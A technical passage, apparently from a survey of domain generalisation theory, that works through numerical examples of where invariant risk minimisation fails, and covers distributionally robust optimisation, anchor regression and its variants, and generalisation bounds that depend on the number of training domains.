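A zero derivative is a weaker condition than the one in the two-level problem. Kamath and colleagues show that the difference matters by changing the numbers so that the digit differs from the label only 10% of the time, and the colour 20% and 25% of the time in the two training domains. One predictor outputs 0.956 when both features are 1, and 0.294 when the digit feature is 1 and the colour feature is −1. Flipping the signs of both features flips the sign of its output. Its derivative is zero in both training domains, so its IRMv1 penalty is zero for every λ. Its training loss is also lower than that of the invariant predictor, 0.8·x₁, so minimising the loss subject to a zero penalty selects it.

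In a test domain where the colour is wrong 90% of the time, this predictor has a loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for plain training and 0.18 for the invariant predictor. All three have an error rate of 10%, because the sign of each one's output follows the digit. Their losses differ because they make the same predictions with different confidence.

More training domains of this type would not rule out the predictor. The derivative is linear in the colour's error rate, so if it is zero at two different rates, it is zero at all of them, including the 90% in the test domain. The two-level problem does rule out the predictor, because the average label for images with an output of 0.956 differs between the training domains. Oddly, the extra solution exists only when the causal feature is reliable, with the digit giving the wrong label less than about 14.6% of the time, so the earlier example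 did not have it.

Kamath and colleagues also found IRM extremely fragile with finite samples. Even if one predictor is best in every domain, the best fit to each domain's sample will differ slightly, so the correct features no longer satisfy IRM's condition exactly.

### How many training domains IRM needs

The original guarantee for IRM is for linear problems. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that the label is a linear function of some hidden causal variables plus noise, and that the inputs are a linear mixture of these and other variables, from which one can recover the causal ones. If the inputs have d dimensions and the learned feature map has rank r, their theorem requires at least

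d − r + d/r

training domains, which must also differ from one another in sufficiently varied ways. A predictor that is invariant across them is then invariant across all permitted test domains. For d = 100 and r = 10, this takes 100 training domains. They found that two were often enough in experiments, and left a theorem for the nonlinear case to future work.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives the exact number of training domains above which IRM uses only causal features in a linear classification model. The features in each class are normally distributed. The causal features have the same distribution given the label in every domain, while the d_e environmental features have class averages that vary by domain. With more than d_e training domains, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only the causal features, apart from degenerate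 cases. With d_e or fewer, it finds one that also uses environmental features.

For example, suppose there are two training domains and two environmental features, each with variance 1. For label 1, the features average 3 and 1 in the first domain, and 1 and 3 in the second. For label −1, the averages have the opposite signs. Each feature relates differently to the label in the two domains, but their sum averages 4 for label 1 and −4 for label −1 in both. The best weight on the sum is therefore the same in both domains, so a predictor that uses that weight meets the IRM condition.

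We can add one causal feature, which averages 1 for label 1 and −1 for label −1, also with variance 1. Using the causal feature alone gives an error of 15.9% in every domain. Using the sum of the environmental features as well reduces the training error to 0.13%, so IRM selects this predictor. If the averages of the environmental features change sign in the test domain, its error is 99%. A third training domain in which both environmental features average 3 would expose the problem, since their sum would average 6 there.

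An image may have thousands of environmental features, while benchmarks such as PACS have four domains. The linear guarantee therefore does not apply to most image problems, even if the linear model were correct.

For nonlinear feature maps, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that has almost no penalty and still fails. They draw a ball around the average environmental features of each training domain, large enough to contain nearly all of that domain's data. The feature map outputs only the causal features inside the balls and all the features outside them, where the predictor behaves as if it came from plain training. With 100 environmental features and one choice of radius, at most about 4 in a million training examples fall outside the balls, and this share shrinks exponentially as the number of features grows. A test domain lies almost entirely outside the balls if its averages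 are far enough from those in training. If the environmental features are also strongly reversed there, the error can exceed 97%.

This construction repeats the two-worlds argument. It proves that a bad solution exists, not that training a neural network would find it, but a guarantee for IRM still has to exclude such solutions. Rosenfeld and colleagues also point out that if the training domains covered the space of possible domains, plain training could be expected to do just as well as IRM.

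### Adding an information bottleneck

IRM has a different problem when the causes determine the label completely. Suppose the label and two features, x₁ and x₂, are each −1 or 1 in the training domains. The first feature always equals the label, and the second equals it 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in the other. A classifier that uses the sign of 2x₁ + x₂ makes no errors in either domain, because x₂ is never large enough to change the sign. The classifier is therefore optimal in both domains, and the IRM condition can't exclude it. If x₂ takes the values −3 and 3 in the test domain and has the wrong sign 90% of the time, the classifier is wrong 90% of the time.

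In 2021, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They penalise the entropy of the features, which measures how much information they carry. In the example, x₁ alone has an entropy of 1 bit, while 2x₁ + x₂ takes four values and has an entropy of about 1.6 bits over the pooled training data. The penalty therefore selects x₁.

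They proved that this works for linear classification if the causes determine the label, the test values of the causal features lie within the range covered in training, and some further conditions hold. They also proved that no method can guarantee a low error in linear classification if the causal features can take values outside that range. For linear regression, IRM doesn't need the test values to lie within the training range, because a line that fits on one interval determines the values everywhere else.

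The invariance penalty is still necessary when the causes do not determine the label, because the other features then reduce the training loss. The entropy penalty does not help if x₂ matches the label in every training example, as the background did when every cat was indoors and every dog outdoors.

### How far variation may grow

Real features are rarely invariant, so it is useful to have a bound that allows for some variation. Ye, Xie and colleagues, in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, define the variation of a feature as the largest distance between its distributions in any two domains, given the same label. They then assume a limit on how much the variation can grow:

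variation over all domains ≤ s(variation over the training domains).

The expansion function s is increasing, is never less than its argument, and approaches 0 as its argument does. If s(v) = 3v, for example, a feature's variation of 0.05 in training can rise to at most 0.15 once we include the test domains. The inequality must hold only for features that distinguish the labels to at least a stated degree, because irrelevant noise may be stable in training and vary a lot elsewhere.

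Let V be the largest variation of any weighted sum of the learned features, with the weights scaled to length 1. If the final predictor is linear in those features, the increase in worst-case loss from the training domains to all domains is at most a constant times s(V). For a general predictor on d features, the bound is a constant times

s(V)^(α²/(α + d)²),

where α describes how quickly the features' densities and their Fourier transforms fall off. If α = d, the exponent is one quarter, so reducing s(V) by a factor of 100 reduces the bound by a factor of only about 3.2. For the linear predictor, the bound falls by the full factor of 100.

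Ye and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For a wide range of expansion functions s, there are problems in which the error of even the best classifier with variation V increases by at least a constant times s(V). The linear upper bound has the same form, but the two do not quite match because the upper bound uses total variation distance to measure variation and the lower bound uses a symmetric version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

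These bounds give a good reason to penalise variation, provided that an expansion function exists. In the pixel example, x₁ XOR x₂ has no variation in training and the largest possible variation at test, so no expansion function exists if the model can use that feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues' construction with balls causes the same problem. The assumption therefore means that the model has no access to features that look stable in training but vary at test, and training data alone can't confirm this.

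### When the causes are hidden or the domain affects the label

The probability of a label given the input can differ between domains even if the causal mechanism is the same everywhere. Suppose a scan is positive for 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. If 10% of a hospital's patients have the disease, a positive scan means a 50% chance of disease. If half of them have it, the chance is 90%. *Environment-Robust Representation Learning with Empirical Bayes* (Slavutsky, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation, in which domains differ only in how common a hidden state is. Its method makes a prediction for each training domain, then averages the predictions, weighting each by how likely the input is to have come from that domain. The method is designed to predict well on average over new domains, not in the worst one.

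The domain can also affect the label directly, for example if hospitals use different criteria to diagnose pneumonia from the same X-ray. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, point out that there is then generally no representation that makes the label independent of the domain, so the representation IRM is designed to find doesn't exist. Their model gives each domain its own random adjustment to the prediction, estimates how much these adjustments vary, and averages over them to predict in a new domain.

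The average error in new domains splits into three parts: the information that φ discards, the imperfect fit of the predictor, and an irreducible part. For example, if half of all hospitals would diagnose pneumonia from a given scan 90% of the time and the other half 50%, the best single prediction is 70%, which is wrong for every hospital regardless of the penalty on φ.

Removing features that reveal the domain can increase error. In one simulation, the label is the sum of a causal feature, the domain's direct effect and some noise. A second feature does not cause the label but is a noisy measurement of the domain's effect. When all the variances are 1, the lowest possible average error, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, is 0.14 with both features and 0.20 with the causal feature alone.

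Slavutsky and Blei also tested their model on four tasks of predicting molecular activity, with groups of structurally similar molecules as domains. Their model was the most accurate on all four, beating the next best method by 2.4 to 13.8 percentage points. IRM beat plain training on three. However, on two of the four tasks, their model's accuracy was the same to three decimal places in every repetition, as it would be if the model always predicted the more common class. Accuracy on these two tasks is therefore weak evidence that the model learned better features.

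If the direct effect of the domain varies smoothly, unlabelled test inputs can help estimate it. In *Chaos Is a LADDER*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume that domains with a similar style, such as forest scenes in cloudy weather, have similar rules for getting from causal features to labels. Their method, LADDER, trains a separate classifier for each training domain. It then measures the style of the test inputs, finds the K training domains with the closest styles, and averages their classifiers, giving more weight to closer ones.

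Their bound on the error in the classifier's weights has terms for estimating the classifiers and the styles, which shrink with more data from each domain. It also has a coverage term proportional to

(K/E)^(1/m),

where E is the number of training domains and m is the number of dimensions in which style varies. More data from the same domains does not reduce this term. With K = 5 and E = 100, the expression is 0.22 for m = 2 and 0.74 for m = 10. Halving it with K fixed takes 4 times as many domains for m = 2 and 1,024 times as many for m = 10. The theorem also assumes that the training and test domains are independent draws from one population, and that the learner already has the correct causal and style features.

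Another difficulty is that different causal structures call for different invariance penalties. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, consider three: the features are independent of the domain, they are independent of it given the label, or the label is independent of the domain given the features. IRM aims at the last of these. Their method measures how badly each condition fails and mostly penalises whichever comes closest to holding. Their bound is

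test error ≤ worst training error + L · (distance to the nearest training domain) + estimation error,

where L limits how steeply the predictor changes with the features. The distance compares the causal mechanisms of the domains, so a better choice of invariance does not reduce it. The penalty lowers only the part of the estimation error that measures how far the chosen condition is from holding. For a test domain with very different mechanisms, this is the first position's problem again.

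On Colored MNIST with the colours reversed at test, Behnam and Wang's method reached 45% accuracy, compared with 27% for plain training and 21% for IRM. All three are below the 50% expected from guessing, and Behnam and Wang chose the penalty weight using accuracy on the test domain. They attribute IRM's result to its enforcing the wrong condition, but a feature that records only the digit satisfies all three conditions in this test, because the digits and labels have the same joint distribution in every domain. The failure must have another cause, such as difficult optimisation or too weak a penalty.

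## Fourth position: the test domain lies within a stated set of shifts

A predictor that uses only the causes is safe under arbitrarily large shifts in everything else, but it loses accuracy when the actual shift is small. The fourth position aims for something more modest. The user states a set of possible test domains, and the learner minimises the highest expected loss over that set:

minimise over φ and h the maximum, over all domains Q in the set, of the expected loss of h∘φ in Q.

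Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model to minimise its maximum expected loss over a stated set of distributions. If the test domain belongs to the set, the model's expected loss there can't exceed that maximum. If the set contains only the training distribution, the method reduces to ordinary training.

For some sets, the maximum equals the training loss plus a familiar penalty, and the penalty weight is the size of the largest shift in the set. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, mention a simple case for linear predictors with squared loss. Suppose the test inputs are the training inputs plus independent measurement noise, with mean zero and variance at most λ in each feature. If the predictor gives feature k a weight of b_k, the noise adds at most λ·b_k² to the expected error for each feature, so

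worst-case test error = training-domain error + λ · Σ b_k².

The right-hand side is the objective of ridge regression, so choosing λ = 0.01 guards against noise with variance up to 0.01. With weights of 2 and 1, this noise adds at most 0.05 to the loss.

### A ball in Wasserstein distance

A more general set contains every domain within Wasserstein distance r of the training distribution. Such a set is called a ball of radius r. If moving an example changes its loss by at most L per unit of distance, the first position's Wasserstein bound gives

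test loss ≤ training-domain loss + L·r

for every domain in the ball. If L = 2 and r = 0.05, the shift adds at most 0.1. If losses lie between 0 and 1, and a finished model has an average loss of 0.05 on 10,000 held-out examples, then with 95% confidence its expected loss is at most 0.05 + 0.012 + 0.1 = 0.162 throughout the ball.

In the first position, the distance to the test domain was unknown. Here the user chooses r, and L·r becomes a penalty on L with weight r. A guarantee on the error rate needs a loss that is at least 1 for every mistake but smoother than a simple count of mistakes, which jumps at the decision boundary.

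Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, prove that the bound is exact for linear predictors if the loss is convex and Lipschitz in the prediction and the inputs can take any real values. If labels stay fixed when inputs move, the highest expected loss in a ball around the training sample is

training loss + r · c · ‖w‖,

where w is the weight vector and c is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the prediction. The norm depends on how one measures the movement of an input. Euclidean distance gives the ordinary length of w. Measuring a move by the largest change in any one feature gives the L1 norm.

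For example, if the predictor is 2x and the loss is absolute error, moving every input by 0.05 in the direction that increases its error raises every loss by exactly 0.1, which is the limit L·r. Logistic loss approaches its steepest slope only for extremely wrong predictions, so its worst case moves a tiny fraction of the data very far. If the inputs are pixel intensities, their limited range makes such moves impossible, and the penalty can overstate the worst case.

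The guarantee for a norm penalty alone also depends on the assumption that every example keeps its label. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues consider this assumption implausible in most applications, and allow labels to change by counting each change as a distance of κ. With κ = 1 and r = 0.05, the ball includes domains in which up to 5% of the labels have flipped.

### Deep networks

For a deep network, L depends on both φ and h, and computing it exactly is NP-hard even with two layers. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues instead multiply the norms of the layers' weight matrices. With standard activation functions, fixed labels and a loss whose slope is at most 1, L is at most this product. The guarantee still holds with the product in place of L, but it may be very loose.

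Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a norm of 10, so the product is 100, but together the layers leave positive inputs unchanged. With r = 0.05, the product adds 5 to the bound, whereas the true constant of 1 would add 0.05. The Jacobian penalty of Shui and colleagues avoids this product by measuring steepness directly. But it does so only at sampled points, and the guarantee requires a limit on steepness everywhere.

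Another approach is to search for the worst distribution during training. *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2025) gives a guarantee for a ball whose radius is the distance from the training data to the worst distribution that its method finds. The guarantee requires the search to succeed, which is hard to confirm for a neural network.

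### Choosing the radius and the distance

If the ball is centred on the training sample, r has to cover sampling error as well as the shift. The Wasserstein distance between a sample of size n and its own distribution shrinks roughly as n^(−1/(p+1)) for inputs with p features, so with ten features, halving it takes 2¹¹ (2,048) times as much data. *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization* (2026) gives a guarantee for test distributions inside such a ball. It notes that the theoretical radius can be too cautious, and its experiments use a radius set by cross-validation. Cross-validation on training data can help allow for sampling error, but it can't show how far a future test domain will move.

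The choice of distance matters as much as the radius. In the pixel example, if changing either the animal (x₁) or the pixel's colour (x₂) counts as a distance of 1, the test domain is at distance 1. A ball of that radius also contains the domain in which every cat looks like a dog and keeps the label "cat", so no predictor that separates the animals has a useful guarantee.

Suppose instead that changing the pixel counts as a move of only 0.01, so the test domain is at distance 0.01. The predictor x₁ has L = 1, so its bound rises by 0.01. The XOR predictor can go from right to wrong over a distance of 0.01, so it has L = 100 and its bound rises by 1. A penalty on L now selects the correct predictor, but only because we chose a distance that gives the pixel less weight than the animal.

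A ball can also allow large shifts in directions where none occur. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, argue that such balls lead to overly cautious predictors, especially with many features. Suppose a linear predictor gives each of 100 features a weight of 0.1, and only one feature will shift, by 3. That shift changes the prediction by 0.3, but a Euclidean ball of radius 3 also allows a shift of the same size along the weight vector, which changes the prediction by 3.

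### Anchor regression

Anchor regression uses the differences between training domains to decide which directions to protect. Rothenhäusler and colleagues developed it for linear predictors with squared loss. For each training domain e, let w_e be its share of the data, μ_e the mean residual (label minus prediction), and σ_e² the variance of the residuals. The method minimises

Σₑ w_e σ_e² + γ · Σₑ w_e μ_e².

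At γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares, since the variance plus the squared mean is the mean squared error. A higher γ adds an invariance penalty, with weight γ − 1, on predictions that are systematically too high or too low in some domains.

The theorem assumes a linear causal model in which each domain adds a constant shift to some of the variables. Hidden variables may affect both the inputs and the label, and the shifts may act on the hidden variables or the label. This is more permissive than the third position, where the label's equation stays fixed.

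Because the model is linear, a shift v changes the mean residual by c·v, where the vector c depends on the predictor, and leaves the variance of the residuals the same. The theorem covers every shift v such that, for every vector c,

(c·v)² ≤ γ × (the average of (c·δ_e)² over the training domains),

where δ_e is the shift in domain e. These shifts fill an ellipsoid, which is longest in the directions where the training domains differ most. For any predictor, some shift in the ellipsoid reaches the limit. The highest expected error over the ellipsoid therefore equals the anchor objective exactly. Multiplying γ by 4 doubles the size of the shifts covered in every direction.

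An example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues has one input x and a hidden variable H:

x = shift + H + noise, and y = x + 2H + noise.

H and both noise terms are independent, each with variance 1. The shift is −1 in half the training data and +1 in the other half. The best weight on x for a given γ is (4 + γ)/(2 + γ), which approaches the causal predictor's weight of 1 as γ grows. The table gives expected squared errors for test shifts of different sizes.

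| Predictor | Weight on x | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2.24 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| Causal | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With γ = 5, the theorem covers shifts up to √5, or about 2.24, and no other linear predictor has a lower worst-case error over that range. But anchor regression beats least squares only if the shift is larger than about 1.5, and the causal predictor beats both once the shift exceeds about 3.5. Choosing γ well therefore requires some idea of how large the shift will be. Shen and colleagues say that without test data this has to come from knowledge of the application, as it does when choosing the radius of a ball.

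The causal predictor is not always the safest choice, even for large shifts. In another example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the shift acts on the hidden variable instead of x, and the causal predictor has a higher error than least squares at every shift size.

### Shifts in variance

Anchor regression protects only against the kind of shift that changes the means in training. If two hospitals have the same average blood pressure but one has a much wider spread, that difference doesn't enter the anchor penalty. Shen and colleagues propose a method called DRIG, which compares mean squared errors instead of mean residuals. It minimises

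error in the reference domain + γ · Σₑ w_e (error in domain e − error in the reference domain).

In the reference domain, the noise, including any shifts, is no larger in any direction than in the other domains. Their theorem again shows that this objective equals a worst-case error over a set of shifts. The set now limits the mean square of the shift, and so both its mean and its variance, and γ multiplies the excess over the reference domain. DRIG is the same as anchor regression when the model is linear, only the means shift, and the reference domain has no shift.

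In one of their examples, x has no added shift in the reference domain, while in a second domain of equal size the shift has mean 0.5 and variance 1. With γ = 5, DRIG covers shifts with a mean square up to 3.125, compared with 1.125 for anchor regression. At the edge of DRIG's set, the expected squared errors are 0.94 for DRIG, 0.99 for anchor regression, 1.00 for the causal predictor and 1.08 for least squares on the pooled data. This order matches the theory, but the differences are small.

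### Rare shifts

An ellipsoid can also have the wrong shape. Londschien (2026) gives an example with two inputs in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*. In the example, 90% of the training data come from domains with shifts of ±1 in the first input, and 10% come from domains with shifts of ±3 in the second. The average squared shift is 0.9 for both inputs, so the ellipsoid is a circle. To cover the rare shifts, γ must be at least 10, and the circle then also includes shifts of 3 in the first input, three times the largest in the training data.

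Londschien replaces the average of the squared mean residuals with their average over the worst fraction α of the data's domains, a quantity known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR). With α = 0.1 and γ = 1, the set covered is a diamond whose corners are the four training shifts. Its area is 6, compared with about 28 for the circle. For this example, the expected squared errors are:

| Predictor | Common domains | Rare domains |
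|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| CVaR anchor regression, γ = 1, α = 0.1 | 3.45 | 2.45 |

The better-shaped set gives lower errors than anchor regression in both groups, though least squares is still best in the common domains. A related method, group DRO, minimises the highest total error in any training domain. It can therefore concentrate on a domain where no predictor does well simply because the data are noisy. CVaR anchor regression avoids this by reweighting only the mean residuals. However, its theorem assumes that the test domain has the average noise level, so it doesn't bound the error in a domain that is both shifted and unusually noisy.

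### Directions never seen in training

All these ellipsoids, and the diamond, have zero width in any direction in which the training domains don't differ. Raising γ multiplies this width, so it remains zero. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) study test-domain shifts in such directions in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*. They call a predictor's worst-case error partially identified in this case because the training data only narrow it to a range of values.

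If the earlier example with the hidden variable has a single training domain and no shifts, least squares gives x a weight of 2, with an expected squared error of 3. The data don't determine the causal weight of x, because the hidden variable could account for any part of the association between x and y. If the causal weight is β and the predictor's weight is b, a shift of size t adds t²(β − b)² to the error.

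The worst-case error is finite only if β is bounded. Suppose β lies between −3 and 3. The added error can then be as large as t²(3 + |b|)². For t = 0.5, the worst-case error is 9.25 for least squares and 13.25 for a predictor that always outputs 0. For t = 2, it is 103 for least squares and 47 for the constant predictor. When t exceeds about 1.15, no linear predictor has a lower worst-case error than the constant one.

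Kostin and colleagues prove the general version for linear models with additive shifts in the inputs. If the shifts in directions unseen in training are large enough, the best linear predictor gives those directions no weight, but its worst-case error still grows in proportion to the square of the shift. In directions seen in training, the best achievable worst-case error levels off as the shifts grow. Anchor regression generally keeps some weight on the unseen directions, so its worst-case error grows faster than necessary, whatever the value of γ.

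The test used gene-expression data from single cells. Each of the 28 tasks involved predicting the activity of one gene from three others. The training data combined unmodified cells with cells in which one of the three predictor genes had been switched off. When the test cells had the same gene switched off, anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors. Once the test data included cells with a different gene switched off, both did worse than least squares. The predictor designed for unseen directions then did best, and its advantage grew as the share of those cells increased.

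This is evidence for the theory, since gene activity need not follow a linear model. It also means anchor regression and DRIG can do worse than using no invariance penalty when the stated set of shifts is wrong. The alternative predictor also needs outside information, namely a limit on the causal weights and some idea of which new directions might shift.

### From linear models to learned features

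Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025), in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, extend DRIG's guarantee to a learned feature map φ. They first learn φ without labels by training an autoencoder, a network that compresses inputs into features and reconstructs the inputs from them. An added loss pushes the features in each domain towards a Gaussian distribution. They then use DRIG to fit a linear predictor h on the features, so the invariance penalty affects only h.

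The guarantee assumes that some true features follow a linear causal model, that domains differ by additive shifts in those features, and that φ recovers the features up to an affine map (an invertible linear map plus a constant). The affine map does not affect the guarantee, because any linear predictor on one set of features is, up to a constant, a linear predictor on the other. Under these assumptions, the DRIG objective again equals the worst-case error over a set of shifts whose size depends on γ.

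The argument would fail if the learned features differed nonlinearly from the true ones. Suppose the true feature is z but the network learns z³. Increasing z by 1 moves the learned feature from 1 to 8 for an example with z = 1, and from 8 to 27 for one with z = 2, so the shift is no longer the same for every example. Sola and colleagues cite theorems under which an autoencoder recovers the features up to an affine map, but these theorems also require conditions on how the features are distributed and how they produce the inputs.

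The map must also stay affine wherever the test inputs fall. With γ above 1, the method is meant to handle larger shifts than those in training, which may produce inputs unlike any the autoencoder was trained on. As with the network that learned sin(x) on one interval, a good fit to the training inputs does not ensure that the map stays affine beyond them.

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) replaces the linear predictor in the anchor objective with boosted decision trees. It notes that nonlinear methods generally can't extrapolate reliably to shifted data, and that existing guarantees cover only linear models, including those on a suitable nonlinear embedding. The argument for the boosted version is based on an intuition from the linear theory that making residuals more similar across domains makes a predictor more robust.

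## Fifth position: domains are random draws from one population

The fourth position requires the user to state in advance how far, and in which directions, the test domain may shift. The fifth position instead assumes that the training domains and the test domain are independent random draws from one population of domains. The test domain need not resemble any one training domain, and the shifts can be of any kind, including concept shift.

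Blanchard, Lee and Scott treated domains as random draws from one population in their 2011 paper *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*. Their example was flow cytometry, which measures many attributes of each cell in a patient's sample. Each patient is a domain, each cell is a data point, and the task might be to recognise lymphocytes. Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf continued this work in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013). According to *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025), both papers assume that the domains are similar, possibly after a learned transformation, and bound only the average error over test domains.

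### The old theory, one level up

A finished model has some error rate in each domain of the population. Drawing a domain at random therefore draws a number between 0 and 1, and estimating the average of these numbers from E domains is the same problem as estimating a model's error from E examples. For a predictor fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average error over the population ≤ average error on the E domains + √(ln(1/δ) / 2E).

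At 95% confidence, the last term is 0.61 for 4 domains and 0.12 for 100, regardless of how many examples each domain has. A million scans from each of four hospitals would give the error at those hospitals almost exactly, but the bound still allows the average error over all hospitals to be 61 percentage points higher. Reducing the term to 0.012, the value for 10,000 held-out examples when there is no shift, requires 10,000 domains.

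A learner that chooses its predictor after seeing the domains also needs complexity terms. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, proved a bound for E domains with N examples each. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every f in the class F satisfies

average error(f) ≤ training error(f) + 2ℜ_EN(F) + 2ℜ_E(F) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2EN) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2E).

The subscript on ℜ, the Rademacher complexity, is the sample size, which is all EN examples in the first complexity term but only the E domains in the second. For linear functions with weight vectors of length at most 1, inputs of length at most 1, and 100 domains of 100 examples each, the two terms are at most 0.02 and 0.2. If the weight vectors can have length up to 10, these bounds rise to 0.2 and 2, so the guarantee is still usable within the training domains but vacuous for new ones.

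Li and colleagues concluded that models need a stronger complexity penalty for new domains than for their training domains. They tested this with linear support vector machines on features from a pretrained network, using six image datasets. The penalty that gave the best accuracy on a held-out domain was always stronger than the best one for the training domains. Choosing the penalty weight by leaving out whole training domains, instead of random examples, raised accuracy from 38.8% to 45.4% on the Terra Incognita dataset but made almost no difference on VLCS.

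### A confidence term that shrinks too fast

At 95% confidence, the last term of this bound exceeds 1 for fewer than 20 domains, so the bound is vacuous for a dataset like PACS, which has four. The 2024 revision of the paper, *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues, 2022), has a single confidence term instead:

5√(ln(3/δ) / 2EN).

Wang, Bai and colleagues, who study Rademacher complexity and domain generalisation, quote the bound in this form, but it can't be right. A correct bound of this form would be much more encouraging, because collecting more data from the same four hospitals would drive the term to zero.

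Suppose half the domains contain only input a, the other half contain only input b, and a fixed predictor is right about a and wrong about b. Its average error is 50%. With a single predictor the complexity terms are zero, so for very large N the bound requires the training error to be at least about 50% in nearly every sample. But with four training domains, there is a 5/16 (31%) chance that at most one of them contains b. The training error is then at most 25%, and the bound fails. The proof accounts for the random draw of examples within each domain but not for the random draw of domains. The two-term version by Li and colleagues accounts for both.

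The revision also bounds the expected gap between average error and training error, and this result does not depend on the faulty term.

### How many domains any method needs

From the bound on the expected gap, Gouk and colleagues derive a limit on the excess error of plain training, which is its average error minus that of the best predictor in the class. Under covariate shift, for typical classes, it shrinks as

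1/√(EN) + 1/√E.

They also prove that no method can improve on this rate for every population. Their proof combines two extreme cases. In the first, the population consists of one domain, so the problem is ordinary learning from EN examples. In the second, each domain consists of a single labelled input, so the N examples from a domain are identical and the learner has only E distinct draws, whatever penalty it uses.

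A population of single-input domains is nothing like a population of hospitals, so the result leaves room for methods that exploit the structure of real shifts. One such structure is coverage. If the density ratio between any two domains is at most ρ, and the domains differ only by covariate shift, Gouk and colleagues bound the expected excess error of plain training by

2ρ · complexity + (ρ − 1) · training error,

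where the complexity term shrinks with the total number of examples. If plain training makes no training errors, plenty of data from one domain is enough.

Concept shift removes this shortcut. Suppose 55% of hospitals would diagnose pneumonia from a certain X-ray and 45% would not. Even with each training hospital's exact diagnosis, a learner must still infer which diagnosis is more common in the population. A majority vote needs about 270 hospitals to be right 95% of the time. If the split is 51% to 49%, it needs about 6,800. A wrong choice adds 10 percentage points to the average error on that X-ray in the first case and 2 points in the second, so avoiding an excess error one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many domains.

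Wang, Wu and Zhang, in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (2024), base a lower bound on this kind of problem. All domains share m possible inputs, and the labels vary at random between domains. Even with unlimited data from each of E training domains, their theorem puts the worst-case excess error of any learner at no less than a constant times

min( (m − 1)/(Eh), √((m − 1)/E) ).

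Here h measures how far the labels are from a coin toss between domains. As printed, the theorem can't hold for h = 1, because every domain then has the same distribution and unlimited data from one domain is enough to find the best classifier. But the pneumonia example shows that the excess error can't fall faster than 1/√E when opinion is almost evenly divided. In the worst case, reaching an excess error of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² domains.

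Wang, Wu and Zhang also varied the number of training domains on Colored MNIST. In each training domain, the colour disagreed with the label at a rate drawn at random between 0 and 1. In the test domain, the colour carried no information about the label, and a predictor that uses only the digit can reach 75% accuracy.

| Training domains | Plain training | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 65.9% | 55.0% |
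| 10 | 72.3% | 72.3% | 66.9% |
| 48 | 73.9% | 73.9% | 72.2% |
| 192 | 74.4% | 74.4% | 72.9% |

The invariance penalties of CORAL and IRM gave no advantage over plain training at any of these sizes. Additional domains probably helped because the colour's relation to the label averages out across them. With four random domains, there is a 1 in 12 chance that the colour predicts the pooled labels better than the digit does, and with 192 that chance is negligible. Each extra domain also added about 7,000 images, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of more domains from the effect of more data.

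### Low error on nearly every domain

All these bounds concern the average error over domains, which can hide failures. Dwork and colleagues point out that a predictor with an average error of 25% might be perfect on three quarters of the domains and wrong about everything on the rest. They also compare a predictor that has 30% error on every domain with one that has no error on half the domains and 50% on the other half. Plain training selects the second because its average error is lower, at 25%, even though it is useless on half the domains.

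A model's average error across domains can still yield a guarantee for most of them if enough is known about how the error varies. Li and colleagues use Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity exceeds its mean by a given amount. If a model's error has a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across the population, its error is at most 10.7% on at least 95% of domains. But the standard deviation over the whole population is usually unknown, and a small spread across the training domains does not ensure a small spread elsewhere.

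Dwork and colleagues instead want the learner to achieve low error on nearly every domain. A predictor fails on a domain if its error there exceeds a threshold τ, such as 30%. The learner should find a predictor that fails on at most a small share γ of the domains in the population. The only assumption about how the domains are related is that some predictor in the class has an error of at most τ − α on all of them, for some margin α.

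If a finished model fails in a share γ of domains, the chance of seeing no failures in E random draws is (1 − γ)^E. So if the model passes in all of 100 newly drawn domains, we can be 95% confident that it fails in at most 3% of the population. With four domains, that bound is 53%.

A learner can also find a predictor that passes in the training domains by chance. To account for this, Dwork and colleagues introduce the domain shattering dimension. A set of domains is shattered if, for every way of dividing it into two groups, some predictor in the class has error below τ − α on every domain in one group and above τ on every domain in the other. The dimension is the size of the largest shattered set. It resembles the VC dimension, with domains in place of inputs and passing or failing in place of the two labels.

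If two hospitals are shattered, for example, the class contains a predictor that passes at both, one that passes only at the first, one that passes only at the second, and one that fails at both. We then can't infer from a predictor passing at the first hospital whether it passes at the second. If every predictor passes everywhere, the dimension is zero, no matter how complex the class is.

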